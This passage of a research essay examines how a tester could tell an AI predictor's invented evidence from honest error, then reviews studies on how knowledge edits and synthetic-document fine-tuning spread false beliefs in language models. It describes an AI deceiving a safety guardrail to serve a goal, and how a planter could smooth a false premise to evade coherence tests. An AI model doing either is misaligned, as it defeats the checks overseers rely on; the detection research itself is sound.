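A serious objection to everything so far is that nobody knows the honest posterior, so nobody can compute P(D). Ville's inequality also protects a suspect only if its probabilities are right, and an honest predictor's often aren't. Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee relative to the honest posterior, which they distinguish from the process that produces events. Held-out outcomes come from that process, so a mismatch between the suspect's predictions and the outcomes could arise because the suspect differs from the honest posterior or because the honest posterior differs from the world.

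Ordinary errors aren't random either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 settled forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that all three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their errors also had an average correlation of 0.77, but this is weaker evidence because Spiro measures every model's errors against the same yes-or-no outcomes. Two forecasters who answered 30% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. These models are old, but newer ones also have consistent biases. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that models including GPT-5.4 were overconfident when judging which scientific advances were feasible, with calibration errors between 0.16 and 0.31.

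A tester can't distinguish one kind of honest error from an invented observation by looking at answers alone. Suppose a predictor starts from a badly chosen prior and therefore gives toxicity a probability of 0.026, while all its probabilities conditional on toxicity are correct. By Jeffrey's rule, those are exactly the answers of a predictor that has invented virtual evidence. The two predictors agree on every question in every context, so no outcome can be evidence for one over the other. They differ in how they reached their answers, and the tester would need to know the intended prior and the data to find that difference.

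Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) meet the same difficulty in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* when they ask how a language model should respond to a new fact. Whether a surprising conclusion is irrational depends on the model's background beliefs, and they knew of no earlier work on editing that had checked these beliefs. They illustrate the point with the raven paradox. Seeing a green apple supports "all ravens are black" very slightly if countless objects remain unseen, but conclusively if the apple was the last unseen object and every raven so far was black. Two reasoners who disagree about how many objects remain unseen can therefore draw different conclusions from the same apple without either making a mistake.

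### What could separate the cases

An identifiable invented observation, such as a clean trial, provides more evidence for telling it from ordinary error. The table compares it with two ordinary errors that produce nearly the same answer about the workers' enzymes. In one, the predictor's prior is too low for every compound of this type. In the other, the predictor learned from records of an older blood test that missed 60% of raised readings.

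| Question | Honest posterior | Clean trial invented | Prior too low | Old blood test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised enzymes in these workers | 0.280 | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| Raised enzymes, given a harmless compound | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.040 |
| Journal report of a clean trial | 0.560 | 0.900 | 0.724 | 0.560 |
| Toxicity of a similar compound | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.026 | 0.300 |

A tester who asked only about these workers couldn't tell the columns apart, but the other rows make it easy. The old blood test distorts answers about harmless compounds, the low prior distorts answers about similar compounds, and the invented trial raises the answer on the journal report. A single invention must shift answers in particular directions and by particular amounts, so the tester can check whether one candidate accounts for all the shifts.

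This works only if the tester names the candidate before seeing the errors it is meant to explain. Any coherent set of errors fits some contrived E, and even a simple candidate will fit by luck if the tester tries enough of them. Suppose a wrong candidate has an even chance of matching the direction of each error. Its chance of matching ten independent errors is 1 in 1,024, so a tester who tries a thousand wrong candidates has a 62% chance of finding at least one that fits. The remedy is to choose the candidate using half of the probes and test it on the rest.

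A good fit does not show whether the predictor invented the observation or got it from the data. If a laboratory fabricated a clean trial and the processing step wrongly recorded it as a direct observation, an honest predictor's answers would match the "clean trial invented" column exactly. The tester has to search the data for the record, as the previous section described.

Another approach is to check whom the errors help. Bengio and colleagues suggest that intention, though hard to establish, can be recognised statistically because it reliably brings about an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. Suppose the tester finds ten unrelated inventions and all ten make harm look less likely. If each invention were equally likely to make harm look more or less likely, the chance of this would be one in 1,024.

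That number depends heavily on the assumption of even odds. If researchers publish reassuring findings more readily, and 70% of accidental inventions are reassuring as a result, the chance rises to 2.8%. The number depends just as heavily on the inventions being unrelated, because ten low estimates that all follow from one bad prior count as one error. Spiro's three models leaned the same way on average over hundreds of questions, and nobody suspects that a preference for "yes" was the cause.

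Errors that track the decision rather than the subject would be stronger evidence of an invented observation. Suppose the guardrail's limit is a 10% chance of toxicity, and the suspect predictor answers accurately for compounds with a 5% or 60% chance but reports 9% for those at 12%. There is no reason a bad prior or an old blood test would produce errors that depend on that limit. But this check would miss a single, simple invented observation that distorts the answer whether or not a decision depends on it. It would also miss a predictor whose goal requires errors in both directions, for instance one that favours a manufacturer by understating the risks of its compound and overstating those of a rival's.

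The designers can address the objection more directly by training a second predictor separately, on the same dataset and with the same prior, as a reference. The outdated records, the biased source and the bad prior should cause the same errors in both predictors, and these errors cancel when the answers are compared. An invented observation that arose by accident in one training run should affect only that predictor's answers. The comparison could even expose virtual evidence, since the reference would give toxicity a probability of 0.30 where the suspect gives 0.026.

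The comparison fails if the reference shares the invented observation. Two networks trained the same way on the same data may well share one, and then their answers agree and the tester doesn't detect it. Partial sharing weakens the evidence. For example, if the reference gives toxicity a probability of 0.10 and the compound proves toxic, the ratio is 3.8 instead of 11.5.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models share errors. They compared 71 models from one leaderboard on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even those from different companies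 with different designs. When models graded other models, they overrated those weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. A reference predictor would likewise accept any error it shared with the predictor being tested.

Adding more references may not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. These models were all trained largely on human writing. Predictors trained towards a posterior might behave differently, but I would not count on that without measurements.

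Training the reference on different data makes a shared invention less likely, but then honest differences between the predictors no longer cancel. One might have been trained on a toxicology archive that the other lacked. Even with the same data, honest predictors will differ somewhat. Turtel and colleagues trained one language model with five proper scoring rules, and the calibration errors ranged from 0.043 to 0.095. The main comparison had one training run per rule, so some of that spread may be luck. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank two imperfect predictors differently even with unlimited data, so scores won't always settle which is better.

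It is probably best to use both kinds of reference. If the predictor disagrees with the same-data reference, that suggests a fault in one of the two networks, and held-out outcomes can indicate which. If it disagrees only with the different-data reference, it makes sense to check the data first. In small artificial worlds, the tester needs neither reference. Hase and colleagues generated noisy sentences from a database of facts, trained a language model on them from scratch, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences, which gave them exact posterior probabilities for comparison. Nobody can do that for a general predictor, but it would be a good way to measure how often reference predictors share a fault.

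### False alarms

How much an alarm should worry the tester depends on how common inventions are compared with ordinary faults. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that out of 10,000 predictors, 10 have invented an observation that matters, 500 are honest but have seriously faulty data or priors, and 9,490 are honest and well calibrated. If the test catches 80% of the inventions, it should also catch about 80% of the faulty honest predictors, because their answers differ from the outcomes in the same way.

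| Kind of predictor | Number | Alarms at a ratio of 20 | Alarms at a ratio of 1,000 | Of those, reference disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented observation | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Honest, faulty data or prior | 500 | 400 | 400 | 20 |
| Honest, well calibrated | 9,490 | 475 | 9 | 0 |
| Share of alarms due to inventions | | 0.9% | 1.9% | 23% |

With the threshold at a ratio of 20, fewer than one alarm in a hundred comes from an invention. Raising it to 1,000 almost eliminates the alarms due to chance, assuming the tester has enough checked cases to still catch 80% of the rest. But the share of alarms that come from inventions barely rises, because the faulty honest predictors really are wrong and more outcomes only confirm their errors. The last column assumes that a same-data reference agrees with 95% of the honest predictors and shares a quarter of the inventions. Using this reference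 helps far more than the stricter threshold, but still leaves about three false alarms for every true one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incremental evidence, the amount by which an observation changes the odds, from total evidence, which also includes the odds beforehand. Confusing the two is the base-rate fallacy. A ratio of 1,000 is strong incremental evidence that the suspect's probabilities are wrong. But if an invented observation and a bad prior predict the outcomes equally badly, the ratio doesn't change the odds between them.

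### From a false premise to a goal

If the errors fit an invented clean trial on fresh probes, the dataset contains no record of such a trial, and a reference predictor gives honest-looking answers, the tester can reasonably conclude that the suspect's answers share a false premise. This doesn't show that the suspect has a goal, since an accident of training could have produced the same premise.

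*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to accomplish some outcome, which excludes ordinary mistakes and other false statements made without that purpose. It argues that distinguishing deception from these requires claims about a model's internal beliefs and goals. For current language models, questions about those beliefs and goals are difficult at best and may have no determinate answer. *AI Deception* (2025) relies less on inner states. It requires that the false signal systematically benefit the system that sends it, lead the receiver to act reasonably on a false belief, and not merely reflect a gap in ability.

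An invented clean trial easily meets the second condition, because a guardrail that relies on the answer will let the order through. The first condition is harder to establish, because one approved order may benefit the manufacturer, but it is unclear how it would benefit the predictor. To show a benefit, the tester would need many unrelated inventions that serve the same end, or errors that track the guardrail's limit. If the predictor needed only one invention, it would produce neither.

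Whether the invention was an accident or was selected because it served a goal hardly affects the decision about the compound, since nobody should order it because of an imaginary trial, but it does affect what the designers do next. If the invention was an accident, correcting it may be enough. If it was selected because it served a goal, the designers could correct the answers about this trial and still leave the goal in place, where it could lead to another invention that they have not thought to test for.

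## How knowledge edits spread in language models

To test whether a false premise changes a neural network's answers to correlated questions, a tester needs a network with a known false premise. Researchers have made thousands of these while looking for ways to correct wrong or outdated facts in language models one at a time, because retraining is expensive. A knowledge edit is a deliberate change to one fact that a language model states, made either in its weights or in its context.

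An edit removes two of the difficulties described so far. The tester knows E, because somebody chose it, and can use the model before the edit as an almost ideal reference predictor. That model has the same training data and biases, so any difference between the two sets of answers comes from the edit.

Researchers who edit a model's knowledge also check for ripples, or changes in its answers to related questions, because they want an edit to produce them. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should also change, and they count it as a defect of the editing method if it doesn't. The same change would reveal the false premise to a tester, who would learn nothing from that question if the answer stayed the same.

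### How the methods work

Most of this work treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Lionel Messi, team, Inter Miami", and an edit replaces the object. The crudest method is fine-tuning, which runs a few more steps of training on a sentence stating the new fact. MEND trains a second network to turn those steps into a more local change.

ROME (2022) relies on evidence that some layers of a language model work like lookup tables. When the model reads "Lionel Messi", such a layer receives a pattern of activity (the key) and returns another pattern (the value), which later layers use to produce an answer. ROME changes the layer's weights so that Messi's key returns a different value. MEMIT edits several layers and can change many facts at once.

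In-context editing leaves the weights alone. It puts the false fact in front of the question, in a sentence that begins "Imagine that".

At first, researchers mainly checked whether the edited model gave the new fact, even when they rephrased the question, and whether its answers about unrelated facts stayed the same. Neither check covers facts that depend on the edited one.

### RippleEdits and MQuAKE

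Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark for those dependent facts, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They use "ripple effects" for the changes that should follow from an edit, whether or not they happen. The abstract gives 5,000 edits, but the three sets add up to 4,000: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false facts about random subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. The average number of test questions per edit is about 19 to 27, depending on the set, and all the questions are about facts within two steps of the edit in Wikidata, a public database.

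The questions fall under six criteria, which the table illustrates with an edit that gives the singer Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table also gives the percentage of correct answers from an edited GPT-2, averaged over the three sets, for the four criteria whose results Cohen and colleagues break down by method.

| Criterion | Correct answer after the edit | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
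| Logical generalization | Prince is a sibling of Carminowe | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson include Carminowe | – | – | – |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | – | – | – |
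| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The edits carried over well to another name for the same person, with accuracy on subject aliasing of at least 86.8% in every setting. They carried over much less well to anything that required a step of reasoning.

Cohen and colleagues tested the three weight-editing methods and in-context editing on five models, from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion), though not every method on every model. They counted only edits that had worked, and only questions that the model could answer beforehand. Averaged over the criteria, the weight-editing methods scored between 38% and 66%. In-context editing, which puts the false fact in the model's context, did best. On the random edits, LLaMA (7 billion parameters) scored 48.7% with ROME and 82.5% with in-context editing, and GPT-3 scored 90.3% with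 in-context editing.

Edits to well-known subjects spread worst. ROME's accuracy on logical generalization with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 53.8% for the random edits but 5.5% for the popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because more facts depend on a popular subject. This is a disadvantage for a tester, because well-known subjects also have the most checkable facts to use as probes.

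In samples of 200 failed ripples from ROME edits, the original answer remained in only 20.5% to 27% of cases, depending on the model. In the rest, the model avoided answering or produced something wrong or unrelated. A tester who could compare these responses with the unedited model's would notice the changes. Without that comparison, the responses would look like ordinary mistakes and wouldn't point to the edited fact.

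*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edited models on questions that require combining two to four facts. In one example, one edit makes James Watt the creator of the film character WALL-E, and another moves the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. Asked for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters, the model should now answer Beijing instead of Emeryville. The test includes only chains for which GPT-J could recall every original fact. Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the questions correctly. After editing with ROME, it recalled 88.3% of the new facts but answered only 7.4% of the questions correctly. With MEMIT, the figures were 96.2% and 7.0%.

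Every link in these chains is certain, so the factor at each step is 1 and the full shift should reach the far end of a chain of any length. The loss therefore comes from the model failing to work out the consequence, not from ripples shrinking along the chain. Asking the model to write out its reasoning first raised ROME's score from 7.4% to 19.9%, which suggests that a predictor that uses explicit intermediate statements, as Scientist AI would, might carry a false premise further than one that answers directly. But extra steps also add chances for error. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) describes a method that breaks each question into a chain of smaller ones and inserts the edits where they apply, and its accuracy still fell as chains got longer.

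Even people who know all the false facts can get their consequences wrong. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that in a commonly used set of 3,000 MQuAKE examples, one example's edits changed another example's correct answer in 998 cases. This doesn't affect the scores above, because Zhong and colleagues applied each example's edits separately. They corrected the set in 2024. If a predictor has several inventions at once, a tester who works out the expected effects of each one separately may get the combined effect wrong.

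### An edited model against the exact posterior

Both benchmarks score answers as right or wrong. Hase and colleagues instead compared an edited model's probabilities with exact Bayesian posteriors, so their work is the closest test of the shifts that conditioning predicts.

They trained a language model on noisy sentences about an artificial world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. The world is made of Wikidata facts, with dependencies between some of the relations. For instance, a person's place of study makes some occupations more likely, and their birthplace makes some citizenships more likely. The sentences total 204 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the language model, which has 83 million parameters, learned more than 90% of the 100,000 true facts.

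The Bayesian model gives each possible object of a relation a starting count of 1 and adds 1 for every sentence that names it. An object's probability is its share of the total count. An edit counts as 1,000 extra sentences, or as just enough extra sentences to bring the new fact to a probability of 95%. The edit is therefore an invented observation, and the correct answers after it are those of a reasoner who has read sentences that nobody wrote.

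Suppose, with made-up numbers, there are ten schools and the corpus contains twelve sentences about where a certain woman studied, all naming school A. The probability that she studied at school B is 1/22, or 0.045. Adding a thousand invented sentences that say she studied at B raises it to 1,001/1,022, or 0.979. If 70% of the people who studied at B are politicians, compared with 10% at each of the other schools, the probability that she is a politician should rise from 0.13 to 0.69. This follows the chain formula, with a factor of 0.6.

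Hase and colleagues made 5,000 such edits by fine-tuning a small addition to the model's weights, a method that other studies have found competitive with ROME. The table covers the edits that should have changed the most probable answer to a related question. The error is the average distance between the model's probability and the exact posterior.

| Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
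|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| A dependent fact about the same subject | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| The edited relation for another subject | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| The dependent relation for another subject | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The edit changed the model's answer about the fact itself and barely affected its answers about other subjects, but answers that depended on the edited fact were nearly always wrong afterwards. In one example, changing where a woman was educated should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's answer did not change accordingly.

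The model's own probability probably moved very little, although these figures measure only its distance from the correct probability. Over all 5,000 edits, accuracy on the dependent fact fell from 0.93 to 0.76. This is about the drop we would expect if 18% of the edits changed the correct answer, the model got nearly all of those wrong, and its other answers stayed the same. If so, the error rose from 0.34 to 0.59 mainly because the model kept its old answer when the correct one changed.

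Before editing, without any false premise, the model's probability for the dependent fact was already 0.24 away from the posterior, averaged over all the edits. That error is larger than the shift in the toxicity example, where an invented clean trial moves the answer on the workers' enzymes by 0.16. A tester could still detect a shift of that size by averaging over many cases, but not if the background errors are all in the same direction.

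Hase and colleagues doubt that ordinary editing could correctly update a model's answers to related questions. A language model learns to predict the next word in a fixed collection of text, and that task doesn't require it to revise its other answers when one fact changes. They see no obvious reason why a few training steps on "Beyoncé's latest album is" should amount to a rational change of belief about Beyoncé. They add that a model trained on many authors may imitate different people in different contexts, so an edit might affect only some of those imitations. But their model was tiny and had not learned the meaning of "and", "or" and "not", and they accept that a larger one might do better.

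*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports an experiment that supports the idea that the result depends on what the editor changes. Injecting a chosen belief into the internal activity of a model fine-tuned towards Bayesian inference moved its recommendations partway towards those the belief implied. A random change of the same size had hardly any effect. A second model, OracleLM, responded less to the injected beliefs.

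This is closer to the failure that would worry a tester of Scientist AI, in which one internal estimate affects many answers. It suggests that a predictor trained to reason in a Bayesian way may carry a distortion into other answers, whereas an ordinary language model would confine it to one sentence. But the experiment concerns a model's recommendations, so it provides little evidence about how a false belief would spread to answers on other subjects.

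### Where the ripples go

If an edit's ripples don't reliably reach its consequences, where do they go? The way the edit changes the weights gives a first answer. Let W be the weights of the layer that works as a lookup table, k the key for the edited fact and v the value that the editor wants. The smallest change that makes k return v is

W' = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / |k|²,

where kᵀ is k written as a row and |k| is its length. Another fact, with key k', then gets a value that differs from the old one by

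W'k' − Wk' = (v − Wk) × (k · k') / |k|².

If the keys have the same length, the fraction at the end is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A fact whose key has a similarity of 0.7 gets 70% of the change meant for the edited fact. ROME also accounts for which keys are common in ordinary text. Later layers can dampen or amplify the effect.

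Conditioning on E would instead shift the answer to B by Cov(B, E) / P(E). That shift depends on how B and E are related in the world, whereas the edit's side effects depend on how similar the keys are. The two match only to the extent that the network gives similar keys to correlated facts. Questions about the capitals of Denmark and Sweden could easily have similar keys because they are so alike, although a mistake about one capital is no evidence about the other.

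In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a related pattern for gradients. A fact's gradient is the direction in which to change all the weights to make its answer more probable. A small training step of size η along the edited fact's gradient g changes the probability of another answer, with gradient h, by roughly η × (g · h). Qin and colleagues therefore used the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which they call GradSim, to predict which related facts would change correctly after edits with ROME and MEMIT. GradSim's correlation with success was as high as 0.85 on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2, but they found no significant correlation for facts that were supposed to stay the same.

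Three kinds of failure fit this account. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". A sentence and its negation share most of their words, and their gradients were very similar. A model asked what language he speaks might answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic", because the edited object had a higher gradient similarity than the correct answer. Edits in English often failed to carry over to Chinese, and vice versa, and the gradient similarities between the two languages were mostly near zero.

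The negation failure would be easy to detect in a predictor that returns probabilities. If an edit raised the probability of both "DiCaprio is Syrian" and its negation, the two would sum to more than 1. A simple check for the language failure would be to ask the same question in several languages and compare the answers.

In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) argue that an edit does more damage to facts that are closer to the edited one in the model's hidden space (its internal activity patterns), and that the damage has no consistent relation to distance in a database of facts. They edited GPT-2 XL and tracked changes in perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, over about 30,000 facts. They report that even the best editing method at the time severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts.

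The results show that facts with no connection to the edit in the database can change a good deal, but they are weaker evidence that closeness in hidden space predicts which facts change. After a single edit with MEMIT, for instance, perplexity rose by 0.62 for immediate neighbours in the database and by 0.48 for those in hidden space. In many of the other comparisons, the direction of the difference varies with the number of edits.

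Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*. Before any edit, they recorded the model's internal activity for each fact at a layer about a third of the way through the network and computed the cosine similarity between the activity for pairs of facts. They then edited one fact in each pair and measured how much the answer about the other changed, using five editing methods on three models. The rank correlation between similarity and the size of the change ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity. Changes were small below a similarity of about 0.7 and rose steeply above it.

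These correlations may somewhat overstate the relationship. Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of ripple sizes, which tends to raise a correlation, and their layer-by-layer comparison found correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3. They also say they haven't shown that the similarity causes the ripples. Still, the pattern held across all the methods and models they tried.

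The strongest connections were often between facts about different subjects. In GPT-J, the statement that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts in a collection of 11,427. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links were between different subjects. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding of almost no effect on other subjects on average. Most pairs of facts have a similarity between 0.2 and 0.6, where ripples are small, so the average could be close to zero even if a few ripples are large.

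Whether a ripple counts as small also depends on the purpose. Baser and colleagues list some pairs as having high similarity but minimal ripples. In one pair, editing Germany's official language to English in Llama 3 changed the log-probability of the correct answer about Poland's language by 1.43. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the probability changed by a factor of about 4. The invented clean trial changes the probability of raised enzymes by a factor of only 2.4, so a tester could see a larger change on a question unrelated to E than on a well-chosen probe.

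### What newer methods achieve

The 2023 scores from RippleEdits and MQuAKE are now mostly of historical interest, as are many of the models. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tested five methods, including ROME, MEMIT and the newer AlphaEdit, on GPT-J. AlphaEdit restricts the change in weights so that it has no effect on a chosen set of other keys. On average, the methods correctly changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same became wrong.

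Their own method, JNO, plans the edit for a group of related facts together and is designed to preserve facts that shouldn't change. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it raised accuracy on logical generalization from 53.8% with ROME to 72.1%, and relation specificity from 36.1% to 72.4%. Across three models and five measures of propagation and preservation, JNO scored between 55.3% and 76.5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2023 ones, because Huang and colleagues made 839 edits in sequence and counted failed edits in the results.

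A more important reason not to read these scores as progress towards natural ripple effects is that JNO first uses logical rules to list the facts that should change along with the edit, and then edits those as well. The competing methods received the same lists. A high score therefore shows that an editor can install a false fact together with some of its consequences, but not that a network given only the false fact would derive the rest.

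Somebody who deliberately planted a false premise could use such a method to remove the most obvious contradictions around it, making it harder for a tester to detect. But they would need a list of the premise's consequences, and such lists are incomplete and partly wrong, so a tester might still find other contradictions. When Huang and colleagues audited a sample of their lists, about 10% of the neighbourhoods contained an invalid or conflicting fact.

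They also found that related facts were more likely to change correctly if training had already made them change together with the edited fact. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that some of an edit's effect spreads through links learned in training. Like the other findings on where edits spread, this is only a correlation.

All of these studies use fairly small models. The largest model whose weights they edited has 20 billion parameters, and the largest in the 2026 studies has 8 billion. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME's edits spread better in larger models, so edits might also spread better in today's leading models, but these studies don't establish whether they do.

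### Coherence tests and probes on an edited network

An edit that stays local leaves contradictions, and a coherence test can find them. Suppose somebody edits the predictor in the toxicity example so that its answer on the clean trial rises from 0.575 to 0.98, and its answers to questions that assume the trial, or assume its absence, stay honest. By the law of total probability, its answer on toxicity should now be

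0.98 × 0.026 + 0.02 × 0.671 = 0.039.

The table shows the gap between this figure and the direct answer, in log-odds, when only part of the shift gets through.

| Share of the shift that reaches toxicity | Direct answer on toxicity | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 2.36 |
| Half | 0.169 | 1.62 |
| 90% | 0.065 | 0.54 |
| All | 0.039 | 0 |

For comparison, Potash measured average gaps of 0.08 to 0.37 in frontier models. Even if 90% of the shift carried over, the remaining gap would be larger than the average for any of those models. A tester would want to repeat the check on several related questions, since individual gaps vary around these averages.

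Coherence tests and probes therefore complement each other. When the false premise doesn't spread, the probes show no shift, but the contradictions are large. If it spreads completely, the contradictions disappear and the probes show their full shifts. With half the shift, the answer on the workers' enzymes would still move by 8 points, and the gap in log-odds would be 1.62. The invented observation that passes every coherence test is the extreme case of complete spread, and judging by the weight edits described here, false premises in language models don't usually spread that far.

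This works only if the model is reasonably coherent before the edit. In Hase and colleagues' experiment, the model's probability for a sentence and its probability for the same sentence followed by "is true" were inconsistent before any edit, with an average violation of 0.40, and editing raised the average to 0.52. A tester with both versions of the model could see the difference over thousands of edits, but a single violation of 0.52 would mean little in a model where 0.40 is normal. The choice of coherence test also matters, because the measures for "and" and "or" didn't change.

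A different problem arises when an edit spreads to unrelated questions, because a tester chooses both probes and controls by meaning. In an edited language model, the answer about raised enzymes might stay the same, while the answer to the hepatitis control changes because the control's internal representation happens to resemble that of the trial. The tester would then conclude that the predictor is simply bad at questions about workers' health.

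With access to the weights, the tester could measure how similar the control is to the target answer internally, and choose another control if the similarity is above about 0.7. The same measurement could help the tester choose extra probes. A large error on one of those would show that something near the target had changed, but not which observation the predictor had invented, because the similarity measures predict the size of a ripple and not its direction. *RippleBench* (2025) describes an automatic way to generate questions at increasing distances in meaning from a chosen topic and to plot how much a model's accuracy changes with distance. The paper deliberately leaves open what a good curve would look like. Distance in meaning isn't enough to determine this, because under conditioning the size of a ripple depends on the strength of the correlation.

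Even perfect scores on the main benchmarks would be little evidence about the weak correlations that a tester relies on. RippleEdits and MQuAKE test consequences that follow with certainty, such as that Carminowe's sibling must be Prince. Their answer keys come from Wikidata, which Cohen and colleagues describe as possibly incomplete or outdated, so the keys can't cover consequences that nobody entered there. RippleEdits also doesn't check whether distant facts survive an edit. Cohen and colleagues' example is that moving the capital of France shouldn't change the population of Poland.

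Probable consequences are much harder to score than certain ones. Hase and colleagues ask how likely a newly discovered species is to be venomous once we learn that it is a vertebrate. The probability should change, but few people could say by how much, and experts might disagree. The relation between a clean trial and a regulator's warning is of this kind.

Scoring answers as right or wrong would also hide most of the ripples described earlier. When the clean trial is invented, no answer in the table used to rank the probes crosses 50%, although the probability for the journal report rises by 34 points. A benchmark that recorded only the more probable answer would therefore show no ripple. To learn whether such shifts occur, researchers would have to compare probabilities, as Hase and colleagues did, but in a model whose answers are much closer to the exact posterior before the edit.

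A weight edit is also an imperfect substitute for an invention that arises during training. The edit changes a trained network, often in only a few layers, and the rest of the network does not adjust to it. An invention that arose during training would develop alongside the answers that depend on it, and the network might learn to derive those answers from it. A closer substitute is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model further on generated documents written as if the false claim were true.

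## How invented documents and false statements in a prompt spread

Synthetic document fine-tuning gives a model something that looks like evidence, which a weight edit does not. If a model trains on thousands of articles that mention a clean trial of the compound, treating the trial as real helps it predict all of them. Nobody has edited the probability it gives to a regulator's warning, so whether that probability falls depends on what the model has learned about trials and regulators. A false statement in a prompt works similarly, but the weights stay the same and the evidence is gone once the prompt is removed.

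The documents really are in the training data, so neither case is exactly an invented observation. The model is more like the honest predictor whose data contain a fabricated trial, but the effects on its other answers should be the same. These experiments can therefore show how far a false premise spreads once a network has it, but they provide little evidence about how often a network would acquire one by accident.

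### Making the documents

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) adapts a procedure that researchers at the AI company Anthropic published in April 2025. The procedure starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim is true, including the claim's background, the reasoning that supports it and some of its consequences.

1. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, and then proposes specific documents of each kind.
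2. It writes the documents, at about 500 tokens each, then criticises and revises them.
3. The researchers put the same short marker at the start of every document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. They train an existing chat model to predict all of this text except the marker.

A standard run used 40,000 invented documents for one claim, which cost about $80 to generate. Models usually adopted a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The marker and the web pages are meant to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated contexts. Without them, a model trained on false trial results for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, could mention the drug when asked about choosing a career in health policy.

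### How far the claims spread

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, and sorted them by how strongly they conflicted with what the model had already learned.

| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | 5 | Donald Trump dropped the tariffs of April 2025 within days |
| Event before they end | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
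| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of the distance |

They compared document training with prompting and weight editing. For prompting, they had a language model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions and kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they broke each description into single-sentence facts and installed them with AlphaEdit.

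Three tests measured how far a claim spread to questions that did not mention it. One egregious claim was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The first test used practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. The second used questions about direct consequences, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries. The third required rough estimates of quantities that the claim should affect, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false account or the true one better, and the researchers left out unclear cases.

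Training on documents and prompting both made the claims affect all three kinds of answer, though less reliably for the egregious claims, while AlphaEdit mostly failed to do so. Some claims affected answers to distantly related questions. The claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, for instance, changed estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Although the documents were all in English, the models gave the false answers just as readily in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, whereas weight edits made in English often failed to change answers in Chinese.

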